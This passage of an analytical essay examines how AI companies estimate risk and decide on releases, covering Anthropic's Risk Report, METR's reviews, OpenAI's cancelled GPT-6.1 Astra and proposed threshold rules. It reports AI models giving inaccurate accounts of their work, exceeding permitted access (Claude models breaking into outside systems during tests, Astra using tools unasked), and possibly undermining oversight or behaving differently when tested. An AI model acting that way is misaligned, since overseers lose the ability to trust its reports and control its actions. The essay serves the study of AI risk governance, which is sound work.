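Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so the conclusion in the first row can't rest on a low probability. It depends on the misbehaviour being minor and on staff catching it. The conclusion in the second row depends almost entirely on the "very low" rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's Risk Report, thezvi objects to the last rating in that row, because pervasive misalignment that had escaped every test would probably escape the other safeguards too. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Anthropic is less confident about the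 third row than about the second, and thezvi finds the arguments there weak because they rest mostly on the company's experience so far.

All three rows also depend on Anthropic's claim, which is not in the formula, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. If this claim is right, the absence of serious misbehaviour in tests and monitoring records is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise that evidence is much weaker, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail.

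Some invented numbers for the second row show how much this matters. Suppose the probability of pervasive misalignment is 0.005, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened is 0.1, and the fraction not prevented is 0.3. The product is 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. If models can in fact undermine oversight, clean tests are less reassuring and intervention is less likely, so the first number might be 0.05 and the last 0.9. The product is then 0.0045, which is 30 times higher. Someone who gives the claim a 90% chance of being right should put the risk at

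0.9 × 0.00015 + 0.1 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0006.

That is about four times the original figure, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Readers can't see this from words alone, because they can't combine "unlikely" beside the claim with "very low" beside the product.

The other two parts of the total get less attention. Anthropic calls the risk from unlisted pathways low because it has thought hard about what could go wrong and believes its eight pathways are sufficient. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people who have just finished such a list are bad at judging what it leaves out. Anthropic also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low. As thezvi points out, that rating alone means the total can't be lower than "low", because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts.

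Another of thezvi's criticisms is that the formulas are accounting identities, true by definition but of doubtful use when nobody can measure the terms. This undervalues the formulas, because they show that a dispute over Anthropic's conclusion should mostly be about covert capabilities and missing pathways. That would be much harder to see in a general statement that the models are safe.

### From "very low" to "low"

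Anthropic rated this kind of risk as very low for nearly a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it very low but not fully negligible, and in February 2026 Anthropic used nearly the same words for its Opus 4.6 model. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August.

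Anthropic attributed that change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had chosen the higher rating because it had become less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether the new rating means the risk is twice as high or ten times as high. The people who disagreed may also have meant different things by it, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did by "serious possibility".

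The incidents were relevant because several terms in the sum depend on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

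The result of the larger search is reassuring about these incidents. But Anthropic made the first search only after OpenAI's troubles became known, as thezvi notes, and at least one break-in had gone unnoticed for half a year. This weakens the claim that staff would probably catch dangerous behaviour in time. Raising the rating was a reasonable response, but the formula did not require it, so someone had to decide that the argument deserved less trust than before.

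### Eleven months without a filter

The Risk Report also discloses a safeguard failure that Anthropic had not known about. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with automatic filters to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers.

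In a common-cause failure, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would normally have shown a problem. Someone who counted dangerous exchanges in the logs would have found none from these platforms and could have wrongly concluded that none had occurred.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the gap had been open for nine months, and rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as very low. The company now says that the report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and has raised the February rating to low. TEPCO's reactor analysts had made the same kind of mistake. A more careful test of the filter would not have helped, because the filter may have worked as measured wherever it was running.

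Suppose tests show that a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, but 1% of dangerous requests arrive through a channel where the filter is off. The true miss rate is then about 2%. If 10% of dangerous requests arrive that way, it is about 11%. The filter's measured miss rate comes from testing, but the share of requests that bypass it depends on a fact about the company's systems that nobody thought to check.

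Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written for signs that anyone had misused the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

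That is probably right, but the search has limits. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 random conversations is compatible with misuse in up to about 10% of the 378. The search could also find only what Sonnet 5 was able to flag. A search after the fact is not proof, since Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one.

A second failure on the same platforms came to light that month. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took customer data or the model's weights.

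Anthropic concluded that the filtering gap made other, similar problems more likely. This is the right way to update an "other" line, and it follows the same reasoning as Turing and Good's estimate, in which failures seen only once are a sign of more still unseen. But these two failures are weak evidence of how many channels nobody has examined, so changing "very low" to "low" may be too much or too little.

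### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In each of the four reviews below it accepted the conclusion, but it was often unhappy with the case for it:

| Review | Risk and models | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed it was very low | Good enough, with some overconfidence |
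| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Agreed it was very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Agreed it was low, as a best guess | Far short of ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Agreed it was low | A warning threshold may already have been crossed |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted draft of the report, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed its staff. An early version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues; the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model might have misaligned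 tendencies that it never needed to spell out, so their absence from its written reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still considered this unlikely because of Opus 4's limited abilities and past experience with earlier models. It also asked Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong.

The second review, METR (2026), was harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing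 answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic was right, but its report had not shown this. A company that bases a release decision on an argument like this is relying partly on luck, and a good outcome can make the argument look stronger than it was.

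The doubts about the survey apply to insiders' judgement more widely. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about which tasks it fails at. They have much less practice judging whether it could replace a colleague, or how much faster the whole company now works. Kahneman and Klein called this kind of uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and a larger sample would not correct for it. METR recommended more detailed questions, a larger sample, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

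METR's reviewers were again willing to agree that the risk from misalignment was low when they reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

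People's reasons for agreeing that a model's risk is low matter more than the agreement itself. If the model is safe because of good safeguards, a somewhat stronger model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, every improvement in capability weakens the case for safety. Two people can therefore both rate the risk "low" on 15 July and disagree widely about the risk of the model released in December.

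METR's support is also less independent than it sounds. The October review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. If Anthropic had overlooked something, as it overlooked the contractor platforms in February, reviewers working from its document would probably have missed it too.

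In November METR published an assessment based on far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's judgement against this evidence. Much of it was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

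Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review its draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful to the record, but noted that one part was more reassuring than the evidence supported. It also described as regrettable Anthropic's decision to fully redact an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. The review took 24 minutes. Its praise is weak evidence because the reviewer was one of the models being assessed, but its specific complaints are more useful because Anthropic could check them and accepted them as fair.

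### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra behaved more deceptively in internal tests than the previous model had. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work it had permission to do without checking with the user. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that this included using external tools and services without asking.

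Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. Jain also described a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but also more likely to push through those put there on purpose. OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model, and train later versions to behave better.

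These accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision. They give no test scores, pass mark or margin by which the model fell short, and they name no outside reviewer. They also omit who besides Jain took part, whether anyone disagreed, and whether OpenAI estimated the harm a release might cause. "Didn't quite meet the bar" could describe a fixed limit that the model narrowly missed, or an overall impression formed after reading the results.

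OpenAI may not have needed a probability of harm to make this decision. It already had a better-behaved model on the market, so by holding back the new one it gave up only the improvement in ability. When the benefit at stake is that small, a modest increase in risk is enough to outweigh it. The tests could show such an increase by comparing two similar models on the same tasks, though they could not have shown whether either model was safe in absolute terms.

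Delaying the model was also an easy decision commercially, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. A company that cared only about sales might have done the same. Holding back a model that customers badly wanted would be more impressive, and Anthropic has a better claim to have done that. In his reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints, Amodei writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it let a limited set of partners use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

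### What a few self-reported decisions can show

These cases show that companies sometimes delay, restrict or cancel a release because of safety tests, and that they can do so without calculating a risk. They don't show how often companies make the right choice. Working that out would require knowing about every model that staff had doubts about, including those the company released anyway. Companies announce the models they hold back, but have less reason to publicise warnings they overruled. Accident reports skew the record the other way, towards releases that went wrong.

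Later events will not settle whether these decisions were correct either. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will learn what it would have done in ordinary use. If a company releases a model and no visible disaster follows, that is only weak evidence that its executives have good judgement.

Some insiders think the companies' judgement is poor. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in 2026 because of how the company was using its discretion. He said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and doubted that rules or laws would be enough without a change of culture. Neither his resignation nor Jain's explanation settles whether OpenAI's decisions were right, but Robinson had helped to write the evidence that outsiders rely on.

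Anthropic had little to gain from embarrassing itself by revealing that a filter had been off for eleven months, or by lowering the grade it had given itself in February, so there is good reason to believe both disclosures. Looking at how releases fit into a company's wider work is also useful, because the contractor gap, the break-ins during tests and the use of Model 2 all happened away from any public launch. METR (2026) argues in a progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for addressing misalignment than checks on one model at release.

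The Next Web found that no rival developer had published comparable disclosures about its own safeguards. Those companies may have had no such gap, found one and not disclosed it, or never looked for one.

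## Proposed rules for using numbers and judgement

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept when they release a model. People who want firmer rules disagree about how much a release decision should depend on a risk estimate. Some would let the estimate decide, some would treat it as one input, and others would rely on a written argument or on measurements of the model's abilities. Every proposal requires some judgement, and a company eager to release its model could interpret any of them in its own favour.

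The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical AI model. The developer's analysts define a catastrophe as an event that kills 1,000 people. They estimate that releasing the model would increase the yearly chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and they treat each tenfold interval in that range as equally likely. The median estimate is then about 1 in 3,200, and the mean is about 1 in 700.

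### Letting a risk threshold decide

Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which the developer models the risk, independent experts audit the work, and a regulator compares the result with a limit fixed in advance. They offer this as one possible arrangement and leave the limit itself to public debate. Existing limits would give the debate little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite these two examples:

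| Activity | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | The invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Two-thirds of the range is unacceptable; the rest lies between the limits |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year | Even the lowest estimate is 10,000 times too high |

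Under the British limits, the result depends on which figure the regulator takes from the range. The mean and the middle value both fail, while the lowest estimate falls between the two limits. In many industries, the operator must reduce a risk in that region until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A rule that only requires the risk to be below 1 in 10,000 is incomplete because it does not specify which figure to use. US nuclear regulators use the mean.

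The rule must also specify which harms to count together. Suppose the analysts divide the catastrophe into 20 equally likely scenarios and apply the limit to each one separately. Each scenario then has a mean probability of about 1 in 14,000 and meets the limit, although nothing about the model has changed. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches avoided this problem. The regulators had set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with one limit for all three, they set it at 1 in 10,000, close to the old total of 90 in a million.

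Touzet and colleagues oppose relying on probabilities alone. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, relies on probabilities least. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead show by observation, measurement or testing that the vessel meets the requirements.

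Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the most severe AI harms must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. They concede that nobody can do this for current models, whose behaviour developers can't derive from a design. Applied today, the rule would forbid releasing the invented model and any other that might conceivably cause such harm. It could still be the right rule, but its supporters would have to defend it as a ban. Even a future proof would rest on assumptions that might be wrong, so it could justify a very low probability but not zero.

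### Letting a risk threshold inform

Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on, and would use them mainly to set capability thresholds. Someone first chooses an acceptable level of risk, models how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. From then on, the company relies mostly on test results, which are less uncertain than risk estimates.

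How well this works for the invented model depends on why its range is so wide. Perhaps the risk is 1 in 100 if the model can coach a novice through making a virus and 1 in 100,000 if it can't, and nobody has tested which is true. In that case, a test of coaching ability would settle most of the question. But if the range is wide because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, the test wouldn't narrow it. That uncertainty would affect where to set the threshold rather than whether to release the model.

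That is still an improvement if the company sets the threshold before it has a finished product it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too loose, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is sensible, since the estimates may well be wrong, but it also gives the company a way to disregard inconvenient estimates.

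The proposed rules would also let risk estimates directly inform release decisions, as long as other considerations count too. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or pay for deeper tests by outsiders. The hypothetical model would get this extra scrutiny, but its release would not be blocked automatically.

Experts convened by the University of Oxford in 2025 looked for a way to choose between describing risks in numbers and in words. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends numerical estimates wherever the error bars are tolerable. Where they aren't, it recommends that risk managers work through a set of representative scenarios, and rely on capabilities if that fails too. Cyberattacks suit numerical estimates because there are records of past attacks and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major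 ones. Numerical estimates don't suit loss of control because its possible outcomes vary so much.

Someone has to decide how wide an error bar is tolerable. The invented model's range spans a factor of 1,000, which is probably too wide, so the scenario method would apply instead. If companies found that method easier to pass, they would have a reason to stay uncertain. The NRC's use of the mean has the opposite effect, because it penalises a plant's owner for poor knowledge.

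### Letting an argument decide

British nuclear regulators formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted it. The developer makes a main claim, such as "the system will not lead to a catastrophe", divides it into smaller claims about each hazard, and gives evidence for them. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether the argument is convincing. For the invented model, the range of probabilities would be one piece of evidence. One assessor might reject the case because most of the range lies above 1 in 10,000, and another might accept it because the safeguards look thorough.

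*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases proposed for AI with those in established safety engineering, and finds that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly consist of an argument, made shortly before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but to argue that a plane is safe, they also show how earlier design decisions reduced the chance of a crash.

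An AI company that followed this advice would have to explain, for example, why it trained a model on texts about dangerous pathogens, or why it chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The advice fits probability theory, which implies that clean test results provide little evidence about very rare failures. But design decisions are weaker evidence about a language model than about a jet engine, because nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect the model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues would get a fuller record of what the company did, but that record might still not show whether the model is safe.

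They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The risk is high whenever the author of the safety case wants a particular answer. The author's job is to argue that the system is safe, so someone else has to look for reasons why it isn't.

Safety cases also need some numbers. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a catastrophe could end humanity, its severity would seem infinite, and even a negligible probability would then be too much. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem. But applying ALARP requires comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Suppose a new filter would cost $10 million a year and halve the invented model's risk. At the mean risk estimate, the filter costs about $14 million per life saved, and a regulator might well insist on it. At the lowest estimate, it costs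 $2 billion per life saved, and the company could reasonably call that grossly disproportionate. The case for the filter therefore depends on the probability that the safety case was supposed to make less important.

### Making companies state their confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, as their personal view. The paper examines the frameworks of five AI companies as of early 2025. The companies have since revised some of these frameworks, but the paper's main criticism applies to any framework built from a list of known dangers.

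In their frameworks, companies list the dangers they can foresee and give safeguards for each. They leave out other dangers, in effect treating them as small enough to ignore. Collman and colleagues show this by adding the words that the companies left out. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it could only mean models that it *assesses* to pose such risks. A dangerous model that passes the tests by mistake gets no safeguards under that policy, and the framework includes no estimate of how often this might happen.

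Collman and colleagues' clearest example is AI that is extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic's framework left this ability out of its commitments because the company didn't understand it well enough. The framework also promised a compelling case that no danger outside its tests carried a substantial risk. They object that "we don't understand it" is no reason to think a risk is small. An estimate that the risk was below a stated percentage would have been a reason.

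They want each company to publish:

- the total risk it thinks it is creating, including from dangers nobody has identified;
- how reliable its safeguards are;
- how often its tests miss a dangerous ability or raise a false alarm;
- how much remaining risk it is willing to accept;
- how it arrived at each figure.

The developer of the invented model would have to publish its risk range and the maximum risk it would accept, say 1 in 1,000. Since the mean of 1 in 700 is above that limit, the developer would have to hold the model back or explain publicly why it was exceeding the limit. This would be useful even if outsiders disagreed with the estimate.

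Collman and colleagues accept that the figure for unidentified dangers would be mostly a guess, but they argue that a numerical guess is easier to correct than an unstated assumption. They also think an honest total would frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist at all. The harder problem is that a company under that pressure might respond to the demand by publishing a low number. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report met part of the demand by including a term for unlisted dangers, but the company rated it in words rather than with a number.

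### Limiting a measured ability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits involve no estimate of harm. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's ability partly by its perplexity.

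Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A lower figure means better predictions. Researchers often express it as "pretraining loss". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026, writing as thezvi) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. The article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who explains that developers could use it to compare their models.

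Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own, but objects that pretraining loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for four older OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher is better.

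| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to game such a limit. If they can't improve pretraining, they can put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's models have tended to score better on automated misalignment tests as their pretraining grew, so a limit on pretraining might favour worse-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that more capable models are also more aware that they are being tested, which could explain some of the improvement.

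The objection shows that perplexity should not be the only measure, but OpenAI proposed using it alongside other evaluations. According to IT之家, Kaplan would benchmark models after all training is complete, test whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, and have outside auditors work inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

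A limit on perplexity would apply to the invented model in the same way whether its true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so it is a poor test of whether to sell access to a model that might help someone make a virus. The proposal makes more sense for Kaplan and Pachocki's main concern, which is AI that improves its successors faster than people can check the results. Nobody has a credible probability for that, but a company can measure loss during training and stop at the limit.

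### What experts and legislators have asked for

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Some of the average scores were:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
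| A company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed far more about who should control thresholds than about whether thresholds should be numerical. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. People from companies were less supportive than the others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.3. They were also slightly against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which the others favoured. These differences are uncertain because only about 25 of the participants who gave their sector worked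 in companies. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was.

Legislators have so far required companies to assess risks without setting an acceptable level of risk. The European Union's AI Act requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to model the most serious risks and estimate their probability and severity, in numbers or in words. They also agree to define risk tiers based on what their models can do, and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must explain that judgement to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model. The Code is closest to the approach of Koessler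 and colleagues, except that the company chooses the acceptable level.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident and doesn't require an official to approve a release. The developer of the invented model could release it under SB 53 if it followed its own framework and described the risk honestly.

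SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, according to IT之家. If his figures count all stages of training, the law's rules on releasing frontier models would not cover those models. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, as Koessler and colleagues warned. They wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, but even that filter can miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

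Some developers now say they want stricter laws. Republic World reports that Amodei called in November 2026 for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented these measures as a minimum and opposed any broad override of state laws. Such a law would still need technical standards for assessors to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems, and that frontier companies' emerging practices often depart from established risk management.

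### Who produces the estimate and who can overrule it

A company that wants to release the invented model could get it below a limit of 1 in 10,000 without fabricating any data. It could leave the lowest estimate alone and argue that the highest should be 1 in 2,700 instead of 1 in 100, which would bring the mean just below the limit. Small adjustments to the inputs also work. If an attack requires five steps and an optimistic analyst sets the probability of each a fifth too low, the estimated probability of the attack will be about a third of the correct value.

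Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate. They also want some assessors to come from outside the company, and think regulators may need to make their own estimates. Using separate assessors would not correct optimism they all share, and the company could still choose a convenient list of steps for them to assess.

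Judgement is easier to distort than a numerical estimate because it leaves fewer traces. A company can ask the colleague who is most likely to agree, or decide what "adequate" means after seeing the results. An auditor with access to the company's working papers can at least ask who changed an estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,700, but the answer matters only if somebody can act on it.

Voluntary delays have the same weakness. Republic World reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its filing for investors, where a false statement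 carries legal risk. The same reasoning supports penalties for false risk estimates. Penalties would not make an estimate accurate, but a company would have more to lose by distorting it.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme keeps responsibility for design, materials, and construction and testing separate so that each can be checked independently. A submarine without the required evidence isn't certified, however skilled its builders are. An AI company could similarly separate the team that trains a model from the team that tests it, and prevent executives from overruling a failed test without an outside body's consent. That body would need its own funding and the right to publish its objections, because a reviewer that the company can dismiss or silence has a reason to approve what the company wants.

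Outsiders can't produce a good estimate alone, because no single group has all the necessary information. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. Caputo and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to supply the information about attackers and weak points. A regulator could go further and set the figures for attackers itself, while the company supplies its test results and an independent laboratory measures the safeguards. The company would then control fewer of the inputs, and two companies with similar models could not get different answers just by making different assumptions about attackers.

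Someone also has to decide whose releases count as background risk. When several companies are about to release equally capable models, withholding any one of them may barely reduce the danger, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Caputo and colleagues add that society bears the companies' combined risk. Ten models that each just met a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year could together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. No company can be expected to enforce a limit on the total, so a regulator would have to set that limit and divide it among the companies.
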